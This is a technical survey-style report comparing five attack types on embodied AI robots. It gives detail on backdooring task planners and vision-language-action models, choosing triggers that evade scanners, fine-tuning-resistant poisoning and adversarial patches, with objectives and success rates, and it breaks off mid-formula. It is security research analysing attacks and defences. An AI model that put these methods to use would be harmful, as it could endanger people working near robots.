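# Attacks on embodied AI compared: poisoning, adversarial inputs, command injection, API abuse and network attacks

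## Embodied AI, the five attacks and how to compare them

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts in it through a machine, such as a robot arm, drone, self-driving car or robot vacuum cleaner. Corrupting a chatbot produces bad text, whereas corrupting an embodied system may make a machine collide with something, drop an object, freeze at the wrong moment or carry out a stranger's orders.

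Early industrial robots repeated fixed movements in workplaces arranged around them. A second generation computed its own paths from mathematical models of the machine and its surroundings, but could not interpret a request such as "clear the table". *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in robotics (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes a third generation that relies on foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of text, images and other data. The planner, which breaks a task into steps, is often a large language model. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

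These newer robots also take in far more kinds of information than conventional robots, which accept structured goals, sensor streams and calls from fixed programs. A robot with a foundation model may act on free-form speech, the text on a package, a retrieved web page or a message from another robot. Whoever controls any of these inputs has a way to influence the robot's movement without direct access to its motors.

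This report compares five kinds of attack. Poisoning corrupts a model or its training data before deployment. An adversarial input is an image, object or signal altered to make a model misread it. Command injection gets a robot to treat words from an unauthorised source as instructions. API abuse uses the robot's application programming interface (API), the set of calls through which programs control it. The interface works as designed but should have refused the caller. A network attack breaks in through a communication link, or intercepts, alters or blocks the data passing over it.

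### The control loop

Take a household robot with wheels and an arm, and suppose its owner asks it to put the blue cup in the sink. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write the loop that such a robot goes through as

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

where t counts the passes. The owner's instruction is u. The robot combines it with mₜ, which is whatever it holds in memory or has looked up, and with oₜ, the raw readings from its cameras and other sensors. Out of these it builds a world state sₜ: the cup is on the table, within reach, and the way to the sink is clear. The model's internal reasoning is hₜ. Then comes a plan, pₜ (drive to the table, grasp the cup, carry it, let go), and an executable action, aₜ, which may be a call to a grasping routine or a string of numbers for the joints. The motors carry the action out,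 which changes the state of the robot, r, and of the kitchen, x. The sensors take a new reading and the loop starts again.

This loop matters for security because errors can grow over many passes. An error that moves the arm a little to the left changes what a camera on the wrist sees next, and the robot chooses its next action from that view. When a model on a server mislabels a single photograph, the error cannot grow this way.

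In a VLA that maps images directly to movement, the world state, reasoning and plan may exist only as numbers inside one network, so there is no written plan to check.

Poisoning happens before the first pass, so the planner or the VLA already contains the fault when the owner mentions the cup. An adversarial input enters at oₜ. For example, a printed pattern on the tablecloth can make the vision model misinterpret the scene. Command injection can enter through u when a visitor with no authority over the robot speaks to it, through the camera when it correctly reads a note on the table, or through mₜ as stored text.

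API abuse usually starts at aₜ. A program on another device calls the driving or grasping routine without any check on who is calling, and this bypasses the owner's instruction, the camera image and the plan. Network attacks target the links between the robot and a phone app, between the robot's own software parts, or between the robot and a cloud server that runs its planner. The formula leaves out these links. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment by Shaikh and colleagues in which an attacker between a vacuum robot and its cloud language model could hide obstacles from the model or replace its safe answers with unsafe motor commands.

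### Two ways to sort the attacks

*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) first divides attacks by whether they exploit external weaknesses, internal weaknesses or a mixture. All five attacks above are in the external category, which has three main groups. Data-centric attacks consist of poisoning. Input manipulation includes adversarial attacks, false sensor signals, command injection and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a language model's safety training). System and infrastructure attacks include API manipulation, flooding a system with requests, and tampering with messages in transit.

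The grouping is useful because it roughly follows who would have to fix the problem, but its categories overlap. Xing and colleagues classify data poisoning as external and supply-chain attacks as internal. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code or parts during development, so a poisoned model that a robot maker downloads from a supplier belongs in both categories.

A bigger problem is that the table in which Xing and colleagues compare the input attacks gives the domain of adversarial attacks as digital and that of command injection as physical. Neither label fits all the examples. Their own text describes stickers that fool vision systems and patterns that an attacker projects onto a surface. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers on road signs. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng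 and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 adversarial attacks on vision and marks 14 of them as physical. Xing and colleagues also say that command injection can arrive by voice or by text, and typed text is a digital input.

The column seems to mix up how an attack gets in with what it does. Xing and colleagues list "physical consequences" as the impact of command injection, and its domain label reflects that impact. The label for adversarial attacks instead reflects the classic method of changing pixel values, even though a car misreading a stop sign also has physical consequences. The same table separates command injection from prompt injection, which it treats as a digital attack on a language model's answers. That distinction weakens once a language model does the planning, because the robot's control software executes structured text that the model writes, as Xing and colleagues observe elsewhere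 in the survey.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by asking where the attacker first gets in. They define an attack surface as the earliest boundary at which an adversary can act directly on something the system relies on and make it untrustworthy. They record an attack as a tuple, ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩, where B₀ is that first compromised boundary, M is the mechanism, P is the propagation path through later parts of the system, and E is the final effect.

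Suppose a note on the kitchen table tells the robot to throw the cup in the bin. The camera and text recognition work correctly, but the robot treats the note as an order from its owner. B₀ is the text in the scene, M is injection through written words, P runs through the plan and the action, and E is a cup in the bin. Now suppose a printed patch makes the vision model classify the cup as rubbish. The cup may end up in the same bin, but B₀ is now the sensor reading. Both attacks use printed paper, but they need different remedies. The robot needs a rule about which sources may give orders to resist the note, and vision that is harder to fool to resist the patch.

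Gong and colleagues also classify risks by where they originate. Liu and colleagues drew on that survey, so the agreement is not independent support. Li and colleagues instead sort by the capability under attack: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and "agentic" functions such as memory and tool use. Under this scheme, backdoors (hidden behaviours planted in a model that appear only when a chosen trigger is present) fall under three of the five headings. An engineer responsible for one component might prefer that arrangement, but it is less useful for deciding where to keep an attacker out.

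Set against the two main schemes, the five attacks fall as follows.

| Attack | Group in Xing and colleagues | First boundary under Liu and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Data-centric | Model, data and supply chain |
| Adversarial input | Input manipulation | Perception and sensors |
| Command injection | Input manipulation | User instruction, stored context, or text in the scene |
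| API abuse | System and infrastructure | Action and tool interfaces, or middleware and services |
| Network attack | System and infrastructure | Middleware, network and external services |

The boundary rule does not give a single answer for the fourth row. Liu and colleagues recognise twelve boundaries, and an unauthorised call to a robot can fall under either of two, depending on whether one stresses the command or the missing identity check. One of the two also covers network attacks. Gong and colleagues separate the abuse of reachable services from the interception of traffic, and this distinction is useful in practice because encrypting a link does not stop an interface from accepting commands from anybody.

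### Why entry and trigger need separate records

*State Backdoor*, a 2026 paper on VLAs, describes a backdoor triggered by the position in which a robot arm starts its task. The attacker first searches for a starting position that balances three aims: the attack should work, the model should otherwise behave normally, and the position should differ as little as possible from an ordinary one. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on examples that pair this position with an action the attacker chose then teaches the model to associate the two. When someone later sets the arm to that position, the model fails its task.

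There is no strange object for a camera to detect, and the joint sensors report the arm's position accurately. An investigator who classified the attack by its trigger would file it under the robot's sense of its own position and start testing those sensors. But the fault is in the model, introduced through the training data. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, B₀ is the model and data supply chain, and the starting position only triggers the existing fault.

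The separation also affects what the attacker needs. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data, to corrupt the model, and the inputs at the time of use, to bring about the trigger. A single entry for "access" would leave out one of these requirements.

### Three measures

**Access** covers where the attacker must be, what they must know or have, and when they must act. They may need to be in the same room as the robot, on the same wireless network, or in the supply chain for its data and models, or they may be able to attack from anywhere on the internet. Some attacks need work before deployment, while others happen as the robot runs.

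Researchers have standard labels for how much an attacker knows. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker is in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. Definitions of grey-box vary, so the same attack could get different labels in different papers. Xing and colleagues use the term for an attacker with partial access, typically through high-level interfaces, while Gong and colleagues use it for one who can see some of a model's internal signals.

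White-box access is hard to get for a proprietary robot, but Gong and colleagues list several VLAs, including OpenVLA and Octo, as public, so anyone can study them. An attacker can also build an adversarial input against a substitute model that may transfer to the real target.

The labels also leave out much about an attacker's access. A black-box attacker with a sticker still has to get into the kitchen, and someone with a stolen password may not need to know what model the robot runs. For this reason, Liu and colleagues add a "system-level" adversary, who can reach message channels, network links, credentials or cloud interfaces. Any account of access should therefore include the attacker's credentials as well as their knowledge.

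Headline numbers can also obscure how much access an attack requires. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports a VLA backdoor that needs only 1% of the training data to be poisoned. Its success rate averages 78.2% across four models and four sets of simulated tasks, 62.7 percentage points above the strongest earlier method. But the new attack first tunes the texture, position and size of a trigger object against the model, then uses the clean and poisoned demonstrations to update separate add-on modules. Someone who only slips a few bad demonstrations into another company's dataset does not control that second step. Gong and colleagues found that backdoors in this kind of work succeed often and are hard to detect, but typically require white-box access and control over training.

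**Detectability** is how likely people or monitoring software are to notice the attack, which can differ before deployment, during use and afterwards. Gong and colleagues give each attack one stealth rating (high, medium or low), which is reasonable for a survey of 96 papers but loses those differences. For example, *AttackVLA* (2025) presents a backdoor that activates only when a particular object is in view and the instruction contains a particular phrase. Otherwise the model performs normally, so it would pass an ordinary acceptance test. When triggered, the robot carries out a long sequence of actions that the attacker chose, which a bystander might well notice.

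An attack can be obvious while it runs, as when a robot stops, and still be untraceable a day later. Finding out that somebody stopped the robot usually depends on records, and Gong and colleagues report that current robots often lack unified logs of what they did, where their models came from and which updates they received.

**Physical consequence** covers how severe the result is, how long it lasts and how many machines it reaches. Severity ranges from a wasted movement to contact with a person. A stoppage counts too, because a robot that freezes while holding something hot is dangerous. Blocking a link may interrupt the robot only until the link returns, while a poisoned model stays poisoned until someone repairs or replaces it. Reach depends on what the machines share. An adversarial patch affects robots that pass it, but a corrupted model or a weak cloud service may affect every robot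 that uses it.

Many studies stop measuring before the robot moves. To show what this misses, Liu and colleagues propose two success rates. The planning rate is the share of test tasks in which the plan satisfies the attacker's goal, and the execution rate is the share in which the final state of the world satisfies it. In a hypothetical example, an attacker corrupts 80 of 100 plans, but only 20 runs end as the attacker intended. The planning rate is 0.8 and the execution rate is 0.2, so a quarter of the planning success carries over into the world. A corrupted plan can fail because the arm cannot reach the target, the robot lacks the skill, or a collision limit stops it. A study that counts a language model's agreement to do harm as a successful attack on a robot does not account for these failures.

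### Hardware, simulation and inference

Evidence about an attack's consequences comes in three grades. The strongest is an effect that researchers produced on a physical machine. The next is an effect produced in simulation, where researchers can repeat a trial thousands of times, but Liu and colleagues warn that the software often idealises vision, movement, communication delays and emergency stops. The weakest is an effect inferred from the access gained, such as concluding that a robot would drive because the attacker could send it drive commands. Such an inference may be sound, but no one has observed the effect.

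Liu and colleagues recommend testing attacks at three levels in turn: in standard simulators, then in tests of whether a digital disturbance survives capture by real sensors, and then on a real robot running its full loop at low speed and force, with an independent emergency stop. Few attacks have been tested at all three levels. Gong and colleagues find that most evaluations are limited to simulation, benchmark datasets or a handful of robot platforms, and say it is unclear whether the real-world results apply to other robot bodies, sensors and controllers.

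In surveys, "physical" can describe how an attack was designed rather than how it was tested. For four of the 14 physical attacks in Li and colleagues' table, the data column lists only a driving simulator or a game engine. Surveys can also err in the other direction. Liu and colleagues record *AttackVLA* as a simulation study, but the paper also reports testing its backdoor on physical robots. Survey labels are a starting point, but the grade of evidence has to be based on the original work.

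The cases in the following sections were chosen to cover all five attacks, not sampled at random from attacks on robots, so they can show what an attack required and what it did, but not how often such attacks occur. Counting publications would not show this either. Liu and colleagues, who coded 58 attack records, caution that such counts reflect what researchers choose to study, and that a neglected kind of attack may be just as dangerous in deployment.

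## Poisoning: a hidden trigger in a robot's task planner

At the 2026 International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS), a group from Binghamton University in New York presented a planner with a backdoor. In the demonstration, a robot arm received a request to serve an apple, with one made-up word added at the end. It put a toy apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and used it on a toy hand. DeGeurin (2026) reported the work for *Popular Science* in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. The headline goes further than the demonstration, but the attack is real, and the group described it in detail.

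### How the backdoor gets in

Many robots send each request to a large general language model that runs on a server and stays the same for every customer. To adapt that model to, say, kitchen work, a developer trains a soft prompt, a short block of numbers placed in front of the request to steer the model towards suitable plans. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) puts the backdoor in the soft prompt and leaves the server's model unchanged.

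Write F for the server's model, P for the soft prompt and x for the request. The robot's plan is F(P ⊕ x), where ⊕ means joining the pieces end to end. When someone adds a trigger word τ, the model receives P ⊕ x ⊕ τ instead. The attacker trains the soft prompt to minimise

E[L(F(P ⊕ x), y)] + E[L(F(P ⊕ x ⊕ τ), y*)]

Here y is the correct plan, y* is the attacker's plan, L measures how far the model's output is from the desired plan, and E is the average over the training examples. The first term penalises any departure from the correct plan when the trigger is absent, so the robot still learns to do its ordinary job. The second term creates the backdoor by penalising any departure from the attacker's plan when the trigger is present.

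The attack supports several triggers at once, so it still works if somebody notices and blocks one of them. Hand-picked words made poor triggers. With ten of them in one model, the least reliable worked 86.7% of the time, and ordinary words set off the malicious plan up to 71.6% of the time. Al Nahian and colleagues then used optimisation to find which word fragments most reliably produced the malicious plan, and sampled their triggers from the result. This raised the least reliable trigger's success rate to 97.5% and cut false activations to 2.5%.

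The attacker must supply the training data for the soft prompt or control the training itself before deployment, and somebody must later get the trigger word into a request. Al Nahian and colleagues also assume that the attacker can see the model's weights during training, which the search for triggers requires. A contractor hired to tune a kitchen robot on an open model would have both the training access and the weights. A stranger who uploads a few bad plans to a public dataset would have much less access and might have to choose trigger words by hand.

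### What the tests measured

Al Nahian and colleagues attacked seven open language models, from GPT2-Large to versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 examples of household chores paired with plans, and poisoned a tenth of the data with each of two triggers. Across the seven models, the attack success rate ranged from 97.3% to 100%.

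That rate measures the robot's written plans, not its movements, and it gives partial credit. The malicious plan had three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut a hand). A plan containing only the first two would score two thirds, although both are also steps in making a salad. Partial credit matters little at scores this high, because even at 97.3%, at least 92% of the plans must have contained all three steps.

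"Clean data accuracy", the figure for normal behaviour, was between 99.4% and 100%, but it only measures how often harmful steps stay out of the plan when there is no trigger. A planner that produced useless but harmless plans would score 100%. To test whether the plans still worked, the group ran them in VirtualHome, a household simulator, on six chores with about 65 to 128 samples each.

For all five models tested this way, the poisoned planners did slightly better on average than the clean ones. With Llama-2-7B, for example, average success rose from 68.8% to 70.7%. Success rates for individual chores changed much more. For the same model, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Swings in both directions look more like noise from retraining than a sign of the backdoor. Given such swings, an owner who noticed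 a robot getting worse at one chore would have little reason to suspect sabotage.

The hardware evidence is much more limited. The group used a UR5e arm with a gripper, mounted on a wheeled base, with a depth camera overhead. They don't report the number of trials, and *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows one malicious run and one benign run on the real robot. So a physical robot has carried out a plan of this kind, but the success rate is unknown. Unlike a toy hand, a person would probably move, and the force limits on a commercial arm might stop the motion.

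### A second model that reads the plan

This kind of planner writes its plan in words, so another system can check it before the arm moves. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, uses a separate language model as a judge. The method first cuts the description of the room down to the objects the plan involves. The judge then checks one action at a time, using the current state of those objects and the earlier actions. If it labels an action malicious, the robot stops. Otherwise, another call to a language model works out how the action changes the room, and the judge moves on to the next action.

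The bookkeeping is there because harm can be spread across several steps of a plan. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, carry the cup to a table and later serve coffee in it, with a dozen harmless steps in between.

For testing, the group took 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviours from a list of 91 they had written by hand. They also tried a much simpler check, in which the judge reads the whole plan and the full room description at once. In the results below, recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

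| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.807 | 0.924 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.855 | 0.754 | 0.856 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.689 | 0.946 |

For these judges, checking a plan step by step worked worse than checking it whole. It caught about as many harmful plans but raised far more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, 31% of the plans flagged by the step-by-step method were harmless, compared with 7% for the whole-plan method. Seeing one action at a time, the judges flagged actions such as approaching a bin. Three other models did badly with the whole plan. Llama 3.3 70B caught 78.7% of the harmful plans, and Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4 caught little more than half. The step-by-step method improved recall for those three, so Altaweel and colleagues recommend matching the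 method to the model. All six judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, so a current judge may do better.

Precision in a test is also a poor guide to false alarms in a home, where harmful plans would be rare. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 10% of harmless ones, and one plan in a thousand is harmful. It would raise about a hundred false alarms for every correct one, and most owners would switch it off.

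The step-by-step check is slow too, since it needs up to two model calls for each action. Averaged over 18 plans, it took about 25 seconds per plan with GPT-4o-mini and 204 seconds with Grok-3-mini. The shorter delay might be acceptable before a chore, but the longer one probably would not be.

Whether the judge could carry the same backdoor as the planner depends on where the poison is. Altaweel and colleagues assume a trusted judge. This is easy to arrange against their own group's attack, because the backdoor is in the soft prompt, and a judge that used the same server model without that soft prompt would be clean. If the server's model were poisoned, both the planner and the judge could be affected. The trigger would still have to reach the judge, which receives the plan, the objects and a list of valid actions, but not the owner's request.

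Shared blind spots seem the more likely problem. Every judge had its lowest recall on plans that would cause the loss of something important, such as throwing away keys or a phone. An attacker who knew about the judge could choose that kind of harm instead of an attack with a knife. The method also assumes that the description of the room is correct. If the vision system has labelled a hand as an apple, neither the planner nor the judge can detect the danger in a plan to cut it.

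RoboGuard, an earlier safeguard, provides related evidence. It uses one language model to write safety rules for the situation and a second stage to enforce them. In the experiments in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard traced back to a wrong rule from the language model, so strict enforcement in the second stage did not stop these plans.

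Nobody has shown PROTEA stopping the attack that prompted it. The researchers tested it on plans into which they had inserted harmful steps, not on the output of a backdoored planner. In their robot demonstration, the arm carries out a harmful plan and drops a medicine container in the bin. This shows that the test plans can be executed, but it does not test the defence on hardware.

### Backdoors with no plan to read

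A VLA has no written plan to hand to a judge. *BadVLA* (2025) was an early demonstration of a backdoor in such a model. The attacker first trains the part that processes images, f, to minimise

‖f(x) − f_ref(x)‖² − α‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

averaged over many images. Here x is an ordinary image, x′ is the same image with the trigger in it, f_ref is the original clean model and α sets the balance between the terms. The first term keeps the internal representation of ordinary images where it was. The second pushes the representation of triggered images as far away as possible. The attacker then freezes this part and trains the rest of the model on clean data only. The rest learns to act well on ordinary images, and when the trigger appears it receives something unlike anything in its training, so its movements go wrong.

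In simulation, the average attack success rate on OpenVLA ranged from 96.1% to 98.3% across three kinds of trigger, while success at normal tasks stayed between 93.3% and 100%. The attacker needs white-box access to the model and control over its training, as a company that trains models for others would have.

"Attack success" has a weaker meaning here than it does for the planner. The formula in *BadVLA* is

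ASR = min(1, (1 − SR_w / SR′_w) × SR_wo / SR′_wo)

where SR is the poisoned model's success rate at its proper task, SR′ is the clean model's, and the subscripts mean with and without the trigger. A robot that fails its task whenever the trigger is present scores close to 100%, whatever it does instead. Nobody has to have chosen the resulting movement, and in this attack nobody did.

Other backdoors give the attacker more control. *TMT* (2026), a study of how to detect backdoors while a robot is running, replays three of them on the same simulated task of putting groceries in a basket. With BadVLA, the arm wanders away from the groceries. With GoBA, it smoothly picks up and carries a different object. With DropVLA, the gripper opens partway through the job. A bystander might mistake the effects of BadVLA or DropVLA for an ordinary malfunction, whereas with GoBA the robot appears to be competently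 doing the wrong task.

Backdoors have been tested on real robots as well as in simulation. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), altering five training demonstrations made robot arms drop an item while lifting it when a common workshop object was in view. On an xArm 6, this worked in up to ten of ten trials. The model mapped images to movement and had no language component, unlike a VLA. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* also includes trials on a real robot, in which the trigger redirected whole movements.

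The study that assumes the weakest attacker may be the most worrying for anyone who trains on public data. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a small open VLA to make a cheap hobbyist arm put a Lego brick on a black square. They then added three poisoned demonstrations to the 320 clean ones. When the instruction contained a trigger word, the arm froze in a fixed position and failed all 90 attempts. Otherwise, it succeeded about 50% of the time, the same as with the clean model. The trigger worked anywhere in the sentence, although it had always come first in training.

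A single poisoned demonstration cut success with the trigger to 6.7%. The unfamiliar word alone had already reduced the clean model's success from 50% to 27.8%, so the poison accounts for only part of the drop. The study covers one task, one model and one arm. LeRobot, the open-source robotics library the study used, had a community collection of about 22,900 demonstrations, and poisoning the same 1% of it would take about 230 demonstrations. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether the attack would work at that scale.

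### Does retraining remove it?

Robot makers usually fine-tune a downloaded VLA on their own clean demonstrations, but the evidence conflicts on whether this removes a backdoor. *BadVLA* reports that attack success remained between 71.2% and 100% after fine-tuning on new sets of simulated tasks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the same attack in *Inject Once Survive Later* and found that clean fine-tuning reduced its success rate to an average of 31.7% on a similar group of simulated tasks, and to 36.6% on a real arm.

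The two tests differed. Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor in a base model before any user had adapted it, while *BadVLA* moved a model poisoned on one set of tasks to another set. The lower figures also come from a team that was presenting a rival attack and had reason to look for conditions in which the older one fails. Those conditions are realistic, though, because an attacker usually can't influence how a customer fine-tunes the model.

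Zhou and colleagues designed the rival attack to survive fine-tuning. They first measured which parts of a VLA change during fine-tuning. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the robot's joint positions, so they trained the backdoor into the stable parts and froze everything else. After clean fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 95.3% of the time on the simulated tasks and 79.8% of the time on a Franka arm doing three tabletop jobs, such as covering an object with a towel. Without the trigger, the backdoored model's success rate was 95.0%, against 96.4% for a clean model.

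This attacker never accesses the customer's data or robot, but must control the base model before its release. The studies therefore describe quite different attackers.

| Study | What the attacker controls before deployment | What sets it off | Where the effect was shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Nahian and colleagues | Data or training for the soft prompt, with sight of the model's weights | A word in the request | Written plans, plus one run shown on a real arm |
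| *BadVLA* | The training process, with full knowledge of the model | A patch or object in view | Simulation |
| Zhou and colleagues | A base model before its release | An object in view | Simulation and a real arm |
| Bühler and Schutera | A few demonstrations in the training set | A word in the request | A real arm |

### What could reveal a poisoned model

Liu and colleagues warn that good performance on clean tasks does not make a model trustworthy. Even after a thousand successful runs without the trigger, testers cannot tell how the model will behave when the trigger appears. Processing the camera image does not help either. The *BadVLA* backdoor's attack success rate still averaged 97.7% after heavy image compression and 94.1% after the strongest noise tested.

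Liu and colleagues instead call for recording where data came from, checking the integrity of model files, comparing models and searching for triggers, and each of these measures catches a different attacker.

Data provenance, a record of who contributed each demonstration and how, is the defense best suited to an attack like Bühler and Schutera's. Their poisoned demonstrations were also crude, each repeating a single camera frame throughout while the target position never changed. Anyone who played one back would see that something was wrong, and a simple script could flag them all. Such a script would miss subtler poison like that of Zhou and colleagues, who re-recorded whole demonstrations with an everyday object in the scene and physically plausible movements. Provenance would not identify those demonstrations as malicious, but once a contributor came under suspicion, the developer could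 remove everything from that source and retrain.

File integrity checks compare a file's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher announced. They detect whether a model was swapped or edited after release. If the publisher is malicious or unknowingly built the model on poisoned data, the checks only confirm that the customer received the poisoned model intact. They also have to cover every file. In the Binghamton attack, the large model on the server would pass any check because the fault is in the robot's small soft prompt.

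Searching for triggers looks promising for planners. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that spreading a backdoor over many triggers weakens existing scanners, which look for one dominant signal, but they did not run those scanners against it. An easy test would be to add random words and check the resulting plans. If random words set off the malicious plan 2.5% of the time, as in their study, a hundred random additions would expose it with a probability of about 92%, provided the trials are independent and the words resemble those in the study. The 2.5% was for a model with ten triggers, and random words might set off the malicious plan less often in a model with fewer. The test also works only because a person or a judge can read the plan and see the knife in it.

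For a VLA, the tester has to look for strange movements or inspect the network's internal activity. *TrustVLA* (2026) is a defence for people who have downloaded a VLA and cannot see how it was trained. It monitors the model's internal signals and can alter the camera image before each action. It is designed for triggers confined to a small area of the image, such as a patch or an object. If the trigger is a filter over the whole image, or cannot be separated from the objects the robot is handling, the defence aims only to stop the robot safely, without guaranteeing that it can continue. It does not cover trigger words in the instruction.

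A defender can compare a suspect model with a clean one trained for the same job without having to guess the trigger, but this requires a clean model. The comparison could also be noisy, because in the household results the clean and poisoned planners matched on average but differed by tens of percentage points on single chores.

None of these studies reports a poisoned robot found in the field. In each, the researchers planted the backdoor in their own copy of a model. The lack of field cases is only weak reassurance, because a robot with a dormant backdoor appears to work normally, and the effect of a triggered one may be mistaken for an ordinary fault, such as dropping an object.

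## Adversarial inputs: altered images that change a robot's motion

Unlike poisoning, an adversarial input works on a model that nobody has tampered with. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied what such inputs can do to a robot arm working near people. It counted an attack as successful only if the robot violated a safety rule, whereas many earlier studies counted task failure. The rules were drawn from ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

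### The attacker's objective

They write the attacker's problem as

minimise ‖θ‖ subject to Φ(f(X + θ)) ∉ S_safe

X is the original sensor input, here the camera images. The attacker adds a change θ of size ‖θ‖. The policy f is the trained model that turns the input into an action. Φ gives the state of the robot and its surroundings after that action, and S_safe is the set of states that satisfy the safety rules. The attacker wants the smallest change to the images that makes the robot's action lead to an unsafe state. A small change is harder for a person or a filter to detect.

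Three rules define the safe set, and each has its own category of violation. A "critical" violation occurs when the robot is using a dangerous tool and breaks the rule

‖x_ee − x_human‖ > T_critical

where x_ee is the position of the end of the arm, x_human is the position of the person and T_critical is the minimum distance. A "dangerous" violation means moving too fast near a person, or letting go of an object too early. A "risky" violation is a collision with something the robot should not touch, with nobody nearby.

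Attacking a robot is harder than attacking a photo classifier, where the attacker can aim for a wrong label. A robot's task has many frames, and no label specifies which movement in an early frame will later bring a knife close to a hand. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the attack leader, which takes the current images and outputs a harmful adjustment to the next movement. A standard optimisation method then alters the pixels until the policy produces roughly that movement. In practice, the method keeps the change below a fixed limit rather than searching for the smallest one.

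### What ANNIE found

The benchmark has nine simulated tabletop tasks, such as cutting an apple with a knife, with three tasks in each category. The group generated about 2,400 sequences of images and actions, trained a separate attack leader for each task and tested each attack on 20 sequences. The targets were ACT and Baku, two policies with 10 to 100 million parameters. Huang and colleagues call them VLAs, but they are much smaller than OpenVLA, which has seven billion.

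The table below averages the results for individual tasks when the attacker altered every frame.

| Category | Baku | ACT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 83% | 60% | 72% |
| Dangerous | 60% | 43% | 52% |
| Risky | 53% | 47% | 50% |

The text of the study gives different averages for two of the categories (52% for critical and 67% for dangerous), which do not match its task results. The rates behind the averages also vary widely. Both policies broke the distance rule in every run when opening a box with scissors, but ACT broke the collision rule in only 10% of runs when pouring wine. The results table does not show how often the robots broke these rules without an attack, so some violations may be the policies' own mistakes.

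These figures are for attacks with white-box access. When the attacker built the altered images using a substitute model, success against ACT fell from 50% to 10%.

The attacker must also change the images after the camera captures them. Huang and colleagues suggest doing this by putting malicious hardware in the camera, tampering with the robot's memory, or intercepting images on their way to a cloud server. Liu and colleagues classify attacks by the first boundary crossed, so interception counts as a network attack that delivers an adversarial input. Authenticating the images sent to the server would stop it without changing the model.

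The hardware test used ACT on a UR3 arm that held a knife and was instructed to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned the knife towards a person and approached them. However, the group had applied the attack to recorded sequences and then replayed them on the robot. The test therefore shows that a real arm can carry out the harmful movements, but not that the attack works while the robot is choosing its actions from live images.

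A bystander might not notice an attack on ACT, because its movements stayed smooth and close to its normal path. Baku's movements changed sharply under attack, so a limit on sudden acceleration might catch some attacks on Baku but would probably miss those on ACT. Huang and colleagues did not test any defence.

### How errors grow over a movement

Each movement changes the next camera view, so an error at one step can carry over to the next. As a rough model, let eₜ be the distance from the intended path after t steps:

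eₜ₊₁ = k eₜ + d

Here d is the new error that the attack adds at each step, and k is the share of the old error that carries over. With k = 0.8 and d = 1 mm, the policy corrects enough of each error to keep the total below 5 mm. With k = 1.1, the same attack moves the arm 57 mm off course in 20 steps. Real errors don't follow such a simple formula, but it shows why the size of a single error is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is.

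Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured the effects that remain after an attack stops. They added an adversarial patch to the camera images of a simulated robot, removed it after a set time and let the same policy try to finish the task. The policy chose its movements in chunks of eight, each lasting 0.4 seconds. They counted time from when the patch began to affect the policy's choices.

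On a set of long tasks, the robot still succeeded in 77.9% of runs if the patch disappeared at that point, but in only 36.2% if the attack continued for two more seconds. Random errors of the same size left 89.9% of runs recoverable, and errors that always pushed in one direction left 87.0%. The patch therefore did more harm than inaccurate movement alone would cause, although Wu and colleagues could not identify the mechanism.

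Every failure came from running out of steps, and no object left the workspace, so some of these robots might have recovered with more time. Even so, two seconds may be too long for a robot carrying a knife.

An attacker may not need to alter every frame either. In one task, an adaptive version of ANNIE altered about one frame in three, mostly early in the movement, and succeeded as often as the full attack.

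### Printed patches and textured objects

An attacker who can't access the image data can still change the scene, for example by placing a printed adversarial patch in it. The patch may look like the visual trigger of a poisoned model, but it needs no earlier tampering. It also differs from a written sign, which the robot reads correctly.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested an 18 cm square patch on a real arm running OpenVLA. The patch was placed in the arm's workspace, facing an overhead camera. With 50 trials per condition, it reduced task success from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. Part of a patch's effect can come from blocking the camera's view. Wu and colleagues found that a patch of random pixels cut OpenVLA's success in simulation from 54.2% to 24.2%, while the adversarial patch cut it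 to 0.8%.

A flat patch suits a fixed camera that faces it. Many arms carry a camera on the wrist, so the angle and distance change as the arm moves. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, dealt with this by putting the pattern on a solid object. They searched for a texture T that minimises

E[L(T, τ)]

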